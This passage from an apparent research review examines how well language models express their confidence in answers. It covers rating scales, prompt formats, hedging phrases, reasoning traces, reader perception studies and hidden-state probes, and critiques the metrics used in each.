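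Their d′ also changes with the scale. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the published figures imply that d′ fell from 2.01 on the 0–100 scale to 1.94 on a 0–20 scale, which raises the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ even if meta-d′ stays the same. A d′ based on the answers would have barely changed, since accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales. Meta-d′ is therefore a safer measure than the ratio.

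### Coarser scales, raised minimums and odd ranges

Dai and Wang first varied the number of steps, using scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. The 0–20 scale did best for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, which they added as a check.

| Model | Most common report on 0–100 | meta-d′, 0–100 | meta-d′, 0–20 | Ratio, 0–100 | Ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
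| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The change in d′ matters most for LLaMA-4-Scout, whose ratio rose by 9 percent while its meta-d′ rose by only 2 percent. For GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, the ratio rose by the same amount when the researchers added randomness to generation. For GPT-5.2, the gain also persisted with a prompt that asked the model to act as a calibrated forecaster and with another that reversed the meaning of the endpoints.

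These gains are small. Dai and Wang give AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, but if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers both follow bell curves of the same width, a rough conversion shows AUROC rising by about 0.005 to 0.02 with the move to the 0–20 scale. Ordinary rewording can have a larger effect. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same fixed answers in different words, DeepSeek's AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with one rewording. Claude Sonnet's fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one rewording and to 0.909 with another. These changes are uncertain because each model had made fewer than ten errors.

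ECE also improved on the 0–20 scale, but much of this improvement depends on how the bins are drawn. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The corresponding drops for LLaMA-4-Maverick were 0.033 and 0.003.

The researchers next kept the maximum at 100 and raised the minimum to 20, 40 and 60, telling the models that the new minimum meant no confidence. A minimum of 20 made little difference. With a minimum of 60, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models kept reporting values near the top of the scale instead of spreading them over the new range.

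This shows that the models adapted poorly to the instruction, but not that their reports became less informative. On a scale from 60 to 100, a report of 95 converts to 0.875, which is below both thresholds, whereas on the ordinary scale it converts to 0.95. A model that ignored the new minimum and gave the same numbers as before would have the same AUROC but a different meta-d′. The thresholds may also be part of the reason the coarse scales did badly, since only the maximum value on 0–5 and 0–10 counts as high confidence.

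Finally, Dai and Wang tried ranges with unusual endpoints, such as 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79. About a fifth of the whole numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, but multiples of five made up 69 to 83 percent of the reports. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 percent of the reports fell well outside the permitted range. Even changing the maximum from 100 to 97 lowered every model's ratio by 0.02. The models evidently don't convert their estimates cleanly to the scale the prompt specifies. Some of the miscalibration therefore comes from how they produce numbers, as the communication explanation predicts.

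### Named categories and the source of the answer

A prompt can ask for a category of confidence instead of a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models seven confidence levels to choose from, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. They compared the results with percentages and with P(True). For each MMLU question, they asked the model for its confidence in each of the four answer options in turn.

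Categories gave a lower ECE than percentages in five of the six models. The averages were 0.50 for categories and 0.61 for percentages. P(True) did better than both, at 0.29. These errors are large partly because three of every four options were wrong, so high confidence in every option produces a large error. Assigning 25 percent to every option would give a Brier score of 0.19, while the models averaged 0.43 with categories and 0.55 with percentages.

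Tian and colleagues also found that phrases expressing likelihood improved calibration. But converting the phrases to numbers can produce some of this improvement by itself. If a model that would have stated 95 percent chooses "high" instead, the conversion used by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues lowers its confidence to 0.83. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their comparison doesn't show whether categories separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

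The main experiment changed who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the answer was in the model's own turn, and the prompt asked how confident it was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the same answer was in the user's message, and the prompt asked about "the answer". This is close to the ideal design because the answer is identical in both versions.

The models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own than in answers that appeared as the user's. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when they stated confidence as a percentage and 27 when they used categories. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 11 and 22 points. The effect also occurred on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options. In the four-option test, stated confidence across the four options totaled 198 to 315 percent on average, depending on the method,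 when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135 to 243 percent when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. Whatever the cause, the extra confidence appeared for both right and wrong answers. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore removes a bias in the level of confidence, which helps calibration. This is evidence of a communication fault in the weaker sense that the scale is wrong, but not that the model had a better ranking of its answers than the one it reported.

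### Several answers and comparison with alternatives

Another approach is to make the model consider other answers before it states its confidence. A typical prompt is "Provide your K best guesses and the confidence that each is correct", where K is a number such as five. Tian and colleagues found that producing several answers first significantly improved calibration.

Later results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues compared this format with an ordinary confidence prompt on five datasets, asking the models to reason step by step in both cases. For GPT-3.5, the format raised average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.652 and lowered ECE from 0.250 to 0.178. For LLaMA 3, AUROC fell from 0.565 to 0.541 and ECE rose from 0.122 to 0.186.

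The model can also rate each alternative separately, as in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), where the model produces the alternatives itself. In the version that needs only the model's text output, the model first lists possible answers, then states its confidence in each in response to separate prompts. The method accounts for how often an alternative is repeated and how strongly it contradicts the main answer.

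An example shows why this could improve discrimination. Suppose a model states 95 percent confidence in its answers to two questions. It then rates two competing answers to the first question at 10 and 5 percent, and two competing answers to the second at 90 and 80 percent. Dividing each 95 by the sum of the three ratings for its question gives 86 percent for the first answer and 36 percent for the second. The original reports were identical, but the ratings of the alternatives show that the model would have given a high rating to almost any answer to the second question.

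The distractor study found that models assigned high probability to many of their own alternatives. This is evidence about self-knowledge only if the model produced the alternatives without outside help. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) includes the correct answer in the prompt for generating wrong ones. For example, the generator receives "Paris" along with a question about the capital of France, and supplies Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux. A model shown such a list gets information it might not have found for itself.

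### Confidence without an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked for confidence and answers in separate prompts, a method they call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. In one prompt, the model reads ten questions and is told to "estimate how many you can answer correctly", from 0 to 10. In the other, it answers the same questions. Its confidence is the estimated count divided by ten.

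They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The table gives the average ECE over these nine groups of questions, in percentage points.

| What the prompt asks for | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and its confidence | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
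| Ten answers and a count of the right ones | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Only the count | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

(The paper's own column of averages has the figures for Claude and GPT-4o the wrong way round. The 58 percent reduction that it reports for GPT-4o is actually Claude's; for GPT-4o, the reduction was 43 percent.)

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, because both prompts ask for a count out of ten. Leaving out the answers reduced ECE in all three models, so the improvement does not come only from asking about ten questions at once. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer dominates the process and leaves the model to fall back on a standard confidence value, but they say that the mechanism remains unclear. (Readings of hidden states, discussed later, provide some evidence on what happens when a model answers and rates together.)

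Part of the improvement comes from generally lower confidence. On college biology, where Llama 3 answered 90 percent of questions correctly, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 because the answer-free estimates were too low. On expert-level chemistry, where it answered about a third of questions correctly, ECE fell from 50.7 to 22.2. A prompt that lowered confidence equally on all questions would also improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones.

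There is some evidence that the new format did more than lower GPT-4o's confidence overall, since its estimates also followed difficulty more closely. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o was more confident on the harder of two question sets. Its average confidence was 77 percent on a set of open questions where it was right 74 percent of the time, and 87 percent on a much harder set where it was right only 31 percent of the time. Without answers, its estimates were 75 percent for the first set and 25 percent for the second, and it answered 74 and 36 percent correctly. Each set had only 100 questions, but the difference is too large to come from a general lowering of confidence.

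So for GPT-4o, the ordinary prompt lost information about which set was harder. A count out of ten cannot show which of the ten answers are wrong, and Xu and colleagues report no AUROC for individual answers. As with P(IK), the estimate may reflect only general difficulty.

The same study found that stated confidence can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The researchers asked the models to answer and estimate their confidence as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. Confidence was higher for the expert and lower for the layman, while accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 and Claude also gave different confidence estimates depending on the gender, race and age of the person they were playing, again with little change in their answers.

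When told to answer as a layman, the model gave low estimates, but its answers to the expert physics questions did not get worse. The estimates fitted a real layman, who would probably do badly on such questions, rather than the answers the model went on to give. A confidence prompt that includes a role, such as "you are a careful expert", may therefore change the number without making it more informative.

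### Cautious and confident instructions

Zhou and colleagues used instructions about confidence more directly. In their method, SteerConf, the model answers the same question under five prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. The mildly cautious prompt tells the model to avoid "giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The very cautious one adds that the model should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

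The explicit instruction to state low numbers lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 percentage points on seven datasets, whereas the milder warning lowered it by less than 2. The model was mostly following the instruction, which does not necessarily improve how well its confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

It did, however, on one task, in which GPT-3.5 counted objects. With the ordinary prompt, the model stated 100 percent confidence in answers that were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, answers given 100 percent confidence were right about 90 percent of the time, and answers given 10 percent were right about 10 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues report a 29 percent increase in AUROC. If the model had no information about its errors, the instruction should have lowered confidence equally for right and wrong answers. This is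 some of the best evidence that an ordinary confidence prompt can fail to elicit what a model knows about its errors, although the model is old and generated new answers under each prompt.

The full method combines the five responses. It calculates

final confidence = μ × A × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

where μ is the average of the five stated confidences, σ is their standard deviation, and A is the share of the responses that give the most common answer. Suppose the five prompts produce confidences of 40, 70, 80, 85 and 95 percent, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 74 percent, A is 0.8, and the last factor is about 0.80 because the confidences vary. The final confidence is 47 percent.

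With step-by-step reasoning, SteerConf raised average AUROC over the seven datasets from 0.562 to 0.751 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.581 to 0.770 for LLaMA 3. These gains are much larger than those from changing the scale. But A is sampling agreement, not stated confidence. The paper also tested a simpler baseline that asked each question five times with the same prompt and measured how consistent the responses were. The table gives the average AUROC on the five datasets used for this comparison.

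| Method | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Same prompt five times | 0.730 | 0.652 |
| SteerConf | 0.754 | 0.745 |

For GPT-3.5, repetition alone produced most of the gain, and the cautious and confident instructions added 0.024. For LLaMA 3, they added 0.093, about half of the total gain. SteerConf also uses the final confidence to choose one of the five answers, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9 to 61.4 percent. Its AUROC therefore applies to a somewhat different set of answers. Choosing the most common answer instead raised accuracy to 66.8 percent and gave an AUROC of 0.721.

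### Reasoning before rating

Zhou and colleagues also tested each model with and without an instruction to "analyze step by step" before giving an answer and its confidence. The reasoning improved calibration, lowering average ECE from 0.418 to 0.298 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.107 for GPT-4.

In some cases, this happened because the answers improved. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, LLaMA 3's ECE fell from 0.748 without reasoning to 0.050 with it. An overconfident model with an ECE of 0.748 can be right on at most about a quarter of the questions. With reasoning, LLaMA 3 was right on 95 percent. Its confidence was very high in both cases, and it became well calibrated because its accuracy rose. Its AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.537 to 0.551.

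Elsewhere, reasoning helped GPT-4 separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.751 on questions about dates and from 0.556 to 0.688 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps, but stayed at about 0.50 on object counting. GPT-3.5's AUROC on the date questions fell from 0.566 to 0.498. The reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested did much better, so the weak results for older models may not apply to current ones.

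Even a large gain in calibration from reasoning is difficult to interpret. A student who says she is 90 percent sure of a sum, then checks her working and says 40, has learned something rather than revealed a doubt she was hiding. Similarly, a model that writes out its reasoning or lists other possible answers may produce an estimate that it would not have formed if it had only stated a number. In that case, the number given without reasoning was poor because the model had little information to report, and the longer prompt gave it a chance to gain more.

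This ambiguity affects the formats with the largest gains. SteerConf adds four more responses, step-by-step prompts add a written solution, and comparison with alternatives adds a list of competing answers. Changing the scale adds no text of this kind, so any improvement must come from better reporting, but the improvement is small. Even if Dai and Wang's figures are accurate, the estimated AUROC gain from the 0–20 scale is less than a tenth of the gap between each model's original score and a perfect one.

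Format therefore explains some of the gap, and in a few cases, such as GPT-3.5's object counting and GPT-4o's estimates for easy and hard sets, it explains a lot of it. The rest could be missing self-knowledge or information in the model that none of these prompts elicits.

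## Experiments on doubt expressed in words

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users about how they check a chatbot's answers. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, so most users have to judge how sure a model is from phrases such as "I think" or "certainly", or from their absence.

When a model expresses doubt in words, it may use a phrase that doesn't match its internal signal, or the reader may misinterpret a phrase that does. Only the first problem is evidence about what the model fails to report, but an experiment that measures what readers believe measures the combined effect of both.

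### Scoring the match between wording and confidence

Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the comparison that most later studies use. They measured how decisively a model words a claim and how consistently it repeats that claim when asked again. If the two match, the wording faithfully expresses the model's confidence.

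Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, calculate the score for a response in five steps:

1. A second language model, the judge, splits the response into separate claims.
2. The judge rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, based on how sure a human reader would think the speaker was.
3. The model under test answers the same question 20 more times.
4. For each claim, the judge gives an extra answer 1 point if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and half a point if it does neither. The average is the model's confidence in the claim.
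5. The researchers take the absolute difference between decisiveness and confidence for each claim, average these differences and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols, for a response with N claims A_1 to A_N:

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ_n |dec(A_n) − conf(A_n)|

Liu and colleagues use the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. Suppose the judge rates the first claim's decisiveness at 1.0 and all 20 extra answers support it, so the difference between decisiveness and confidence is zero. Suppose the judge rates the second at 0.5 because of "possibly". If 17 extra answers give 1961, one gives another year and two don't mention his birth, confidence is (17 + 1)/20 = 0.9. The difference is then 0.4, and the response scores 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Without "possibly", it would have scored 0.95. The hedge would have been appropriate if only eight extra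 answers had given 1961 and ten had given other years, because confidence would then have been 0.45.

The score does not depend on whether the answer is true. If a model wrongly names James Monroe as the third president in all 20 extra answers, the unhedged statement "James Monroe was the third president" gets a perfect score of 1. The score therefore measures only communication, and a model with poor self-knowledge can still achieve faithful expression.

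Both measurements are noisy. On 300 short answers containing hedges, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedges, compared with 0.21 for the original scoring method of Yona and colleagues. The 20 extra answers in *MetaFaith* came from beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, so the resulting confidence may differ from agreement among ordinarily sampled answers.

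### Firm wording and the effect of prompts

Yona and colleagues tested large Gemini and GPT models on two sets of short factual questions and concluded that the models conveyed their uncertainty poorly. The models did not hedge unless explicitly prompted to express uncertainty, and even then their average decisiveness fell only slightly.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. For each dataset, they sorted the responses into ten bins by the model's confidence, averaged the faithfulness score within each bin, and weighted the bins equally. Equal weighting stops a model from scoring well just because it is nearly always confident and always sounds confident.

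If each response makes one claim and every bin contains some responses, a model that words everything with full decisiveness gets a summary score of about 0.5. A model that hedges everything to a decisiveness of 0.5 scores about 0.75, because its decisiveness differs from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. It gets this higher score even though its wording would not help a reader tell which claims to doubt.

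With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their wording was often almost fully decisive even when their confidence was very low. Choosing the best of five simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. But wording still did not follow confidence closely. Across datasets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

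They then developed longer prompts, also called MetaFaith. The most effective version described the model as very good at sensing when it was right or wrong, and included examples of hedging phrases. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten variants. The table gives scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The "hedges only" prompts left out the description of the model's self-awareness. Each range runs between the average scores for the two prompt writers.

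| Model | Plain request for uncertainty | Hedges only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

A prompt like this contains no information about which answers are wrong, so a real improvement in faithfulness would support the communication explanation. However, none of these scores is higher than the 0.75 that a model could get by hedging everything equally. The hedging phrases alone also produced between half and four fifths of the gain. The prompts may have led the models to match their wording to their confidence, or just made firm models moderately hesitant about everything. Liu and colleagues evaluated the prompts by this score and by accuracy, and these measures can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

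People also compared the MetaFaith responses with those from the plain request, and preferred the MetaFaith version 83 percent of the time. This suggests that the new wording was more useful or more pleasant to read, but it does not show that the hedges were on the right claims.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

The judge in these studies rates hedges as a person would read them, but a model might use "perhaps" differently, for instance whenever its confidence is about 90 percent. If it did so consistently, a reader could learn what the word meant, and the problem would be no worse than a wrong numerical scale.

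In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by repeated sampling. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average is 0.7. They also calculated this average for sentences with no hedge.

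They then used each hedge's value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing that hedge. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, when the value and the sentences came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different datasets. They also ranked the hedges by value in each dataset and correlated the rankings between datasets. The table lists five models for which they repeated the ranking without unhedged sentences.

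| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other dataset | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five models, much of the agreement in ranking came from whether they hedged at all. A reader could learn something from whether Qwen3 32B hedged, but little from which hedge it chose.

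The low errors within a dataset are weak evidence that a model's choice of hedge reflects its confidence. If every hedge has nearly the same value, that value can predict confidence fairly well even though the choice of hedge means almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error of all the models, at 0.08, but its hedges and those of Gemini 3 Flash also differed least in value. Liu and Cohan found that confidence generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1 within a task, so a narrow range of confidence does not explain why the hedges had such similar values.

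The value of a hedge also changed with the difficulty of the questions. For GPT-5, the correlation between a hedge's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy there averaged 0.63. The same phrase therefore tended to stand for higher confidence on easy subjects than on hard ones, which a fixed table converting hedges to percentages could not correct.

Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four of the models. The prompt reduced the spread between the hedges' values by 29 to 55 percent, so the choice of hedge became even less informative. This fits the suspicion that such prompts make models hedge more evenly instead of more accurately, but does not directly prove it.

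### Reasoning models and the choice of internal signal

Reasoning models write much more text in which they can express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" and "maybe I made a mistake". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this doubt tracks the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. The same Yale group produced the hedge study and *MetaFaith*, so much of the evidence on faithful expression depends on one group's methods.

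Sampling whole new answers works poorly because a second attempt may take different steps. The researchers therefore kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also used two signals that need no repeated sampling. One measures how much the model concentrates probability on a few possible next tokens. The other combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries forward doubt from earlier steps.

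In the same text, the wording appeared to follow the model's confidence fairly well when confidence was measured by token probability, but barely when it was measured by sampling agreement. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability signal and 0.10 with sampling agreement. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.45 with token probability, 0.21 with the signal based on hidden states and 0.16 with sampling agreement.

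Token probability may have an unfair advantage in this comparison because it applies to the wording itself. A model can assign high probability to the words "let me check" even when its confidence in the calculation is low. This signal also has no natural scale from 0 to 1, which is a problem for the faithfulness score. Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1, so its distance from decisiveness depends partly on that choice. The rank correlations are less sensitive to the scaling.

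The researchers also compared two ordinary models with versions that others had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Confidence here is the token-probability signal. The faithfulness score is a modified version of the one in *MetaFaith*, so the scores in the table can't be compared with those in that paper.

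| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

After training, the models sounded much less sure, but Llama's confidence rose and Qwen's fell only slightly. The models probably learned the hesitant style of the reasoning they imitated. Some of that hesitation may be part of solving a problem rather than a statement of doubt, since "let me check" can introduce a routine check. Either way, users can't judge a model's confidence from the hesitant phrases in its reasoning trace.

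By contrast, a version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning sounded more decisive than the standard reasoning version, though its token-level confidence was lower. Its faithfulness score on difficult expert questions was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for the standard version. How doubtful a model sounds therefore depends heavily on the text it learned to imitate.

With reasoning models, the prompts from *MetaFaith* made some answers more accurate but barely changed the average faithfulness score with any of the three signals. The earlier gains may not carry over to long reasoning, or may have depended on how the earlier study measured confidence.

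### Rewriting hedges from an external score

If poor wording is the problem, one solution is to leave the choice of hedge to a separate system. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method that changes the hedges after the model has answered. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Several language models read the response and estimate how likely a reader would think it is to be correct. Their estimates form a distribution. Its average shows how confident the response sounds, and its spread shows how much readers might disagree.
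2. A recalibration formula replaces the average with a better calibrated one.
3. The system searches a list of hedging phrases for those that convey about the same confidence as the corrected distribution.
4. Another language model rewrites the response using those phrases.

The correction in step 2 is

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

where μ is the original average, μ′ is the corrected one, and w and b are two fitted numbers. The logit function stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, and σ reverses it. Suppose a response sounds 90 percent certain but the formula corrects this to 60. The system might then replace "is certainly" with "is probably".

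Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of questions and report improvements of up to 66 percent in faithfulness and 58 percent in calibration. Their "faithfulness" measures how far readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning whether the answer was right, which is different from faithful expression. In one check, wrong answers in confident wording that readers agreed about had an average error of 2.93, while right answers in more doubtful wording had 0.55. The confident statement about James Monroe would do badly on this measure, even if the model repeated it in every sample.

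The improvements therefore show that a rewrite can put a better confidence number into words when that number comes from a set of marked answers. They don't show that the wording came closer to the model's own confidence. Like any recalibration, the formula in step 2 corrects the scale of the confidence scores but doesn't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The method can also start from token probability or repeated sampling, which makes it closer to a test of the communication explanation. If the rewritten hedges matched sampling agreement better than the original ones, the original wording must have left out information that sampling provides. But this would show a wording problem only relative to sampling. The model may not have had that information when it wrote its answer, and the same rewrite could move the wording further from token probability, as the disagreement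 between signals in reasoning models suggests.

### What readers infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence that people place in its answers. Internal confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and as P(True) for trivia questions. In experiments with 301 participants, each person read 40 questions with the model's answers and, in most cases, its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The participants did not see the model's internal confidence.

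The table gives the AUROC of each when participants read the model's ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | Model's internal signal | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal signals separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, which probably raised the internal signal's score. Their published formula also gives no credit for ties. If they applied it literally, it would lower readers' scores more than the model's, because readers are more likely to give two answers the same probability.

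Another experiment helps to show whether the models worded their doubt poorly or readers misread it. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answers, regardless of their internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose clearly with each stronger phrase. They understood the order of the phrases, so the poor results with ordinary explanations were at least partly due to what the explanations left out.

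But readers were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though length was not meant to express confidence. The explanations came in three lengths, with medians of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty. A model that matches its hedges to its confidence can therefore still make readers overconfident by explaining at length.

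Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the internal signal. They kept only the ratings where a "not sure" explanation went with low model confidence, a "somewhat sure" one with medium confidence and a "sure" one with high confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though a gap generally remained. This is good evidence that ordinary explanations fail to convey information that token probabilities contain. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy did not improve, probably because they lacked the expertise to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the model's.

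Warren and colleagues found a much weaker response to confidence signals in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the participant, the answer appeared alone, with a confidence label or percentage, with source icons, or with source icons and wording that made it sound more or less certain.

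On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and low confidence at 3.62. This difference did not vary significantly between labels, percentages and wording. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. The level of confidence still did, with trust falling by an average of 0.57 points when the chatbot had claimed high confidence and 0.41 when it had claimed low confidence.

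The design may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study rated 40 answers and could compare a hesitant one with a confident one. In the larger experiment, a person who saw "30 percent" had no other answer from the same chatbot to compare it with. Warren and colleagues suggest that showing each person only one indicator may have weakened the effect.

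They also interviewed eight chatbot users about what "confidence" meant to them. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but a user who thinks "85 percent confident" means "already checked" will trust the answer too much even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

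## Reading uncertainty from a model's hidden states

Supporters of the communication explanation rely heavily on probes, which predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is right. But a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

### How a correctness probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers record hidden states at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the prompt. They label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or have the model try each question many times and use the share of right answers as the label. They fit the weights w and constant b on one set of questions, choose the layer and other settings on a second, and test the probe on a third.

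In ridge regression, a common way to fit the probe, w and b are the values that minimize

Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here h_i is the hidden state for question i, y_i is its label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could match a few hundred labels exactly, even if the hidden states contained nothing useful.

Probes need to be tested on new questions because they can perform much worse on them than on the questions used for fitting. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to about 200 trivia questions. On those questions, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 and an ECE of at most 0.002. On held-out questions, its AUROC fell to 0.848 and its ECE rose to 0.118.

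Larger predictors have the same problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained an entire language model to predict whether answers were right. With longer training, its error on the training questions kept falling, but its Brier score on other subjects worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. With limited training, its AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of a model trained to state its confidence, and 0.078 higher on other subjects. Both models learned from marked answers, so the labels alone don't explain the difference. But training changes all the weights of such a predictor, so it may compute things the original model never did. A linear probe on unchanged hidden states is better evidence of what the original model contained.

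A common control is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly shuffled labels. If the shuffled-label probe still does well on new questions, the test is flawed. A probe that passes this control has found a real pattern, but that pattern may only reflect which questions are hard.

### A probe for accuracy and a probe for stated confidence

Miao and Ungar tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), MMLU, trivia and TruthfulQA. They used separate prompts to request an answer alone, a confidence rating from 0 to 100 without a solution, and both together.

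With the answer-only prompt, they trained a probe to predict how often the model got each question right over 50 attempts. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading at layer 21 correlated at 0.80 with that success rate. The readings for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.91 if both sets were normally distributed with equal variance. On test questions, the best probe explained 55 percent of the variation in accuracy.

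The hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model started its answer, so all 50 attempts at a question have the same reading. That reading can predict how often the model will get the question right, but not which attempts will fail.

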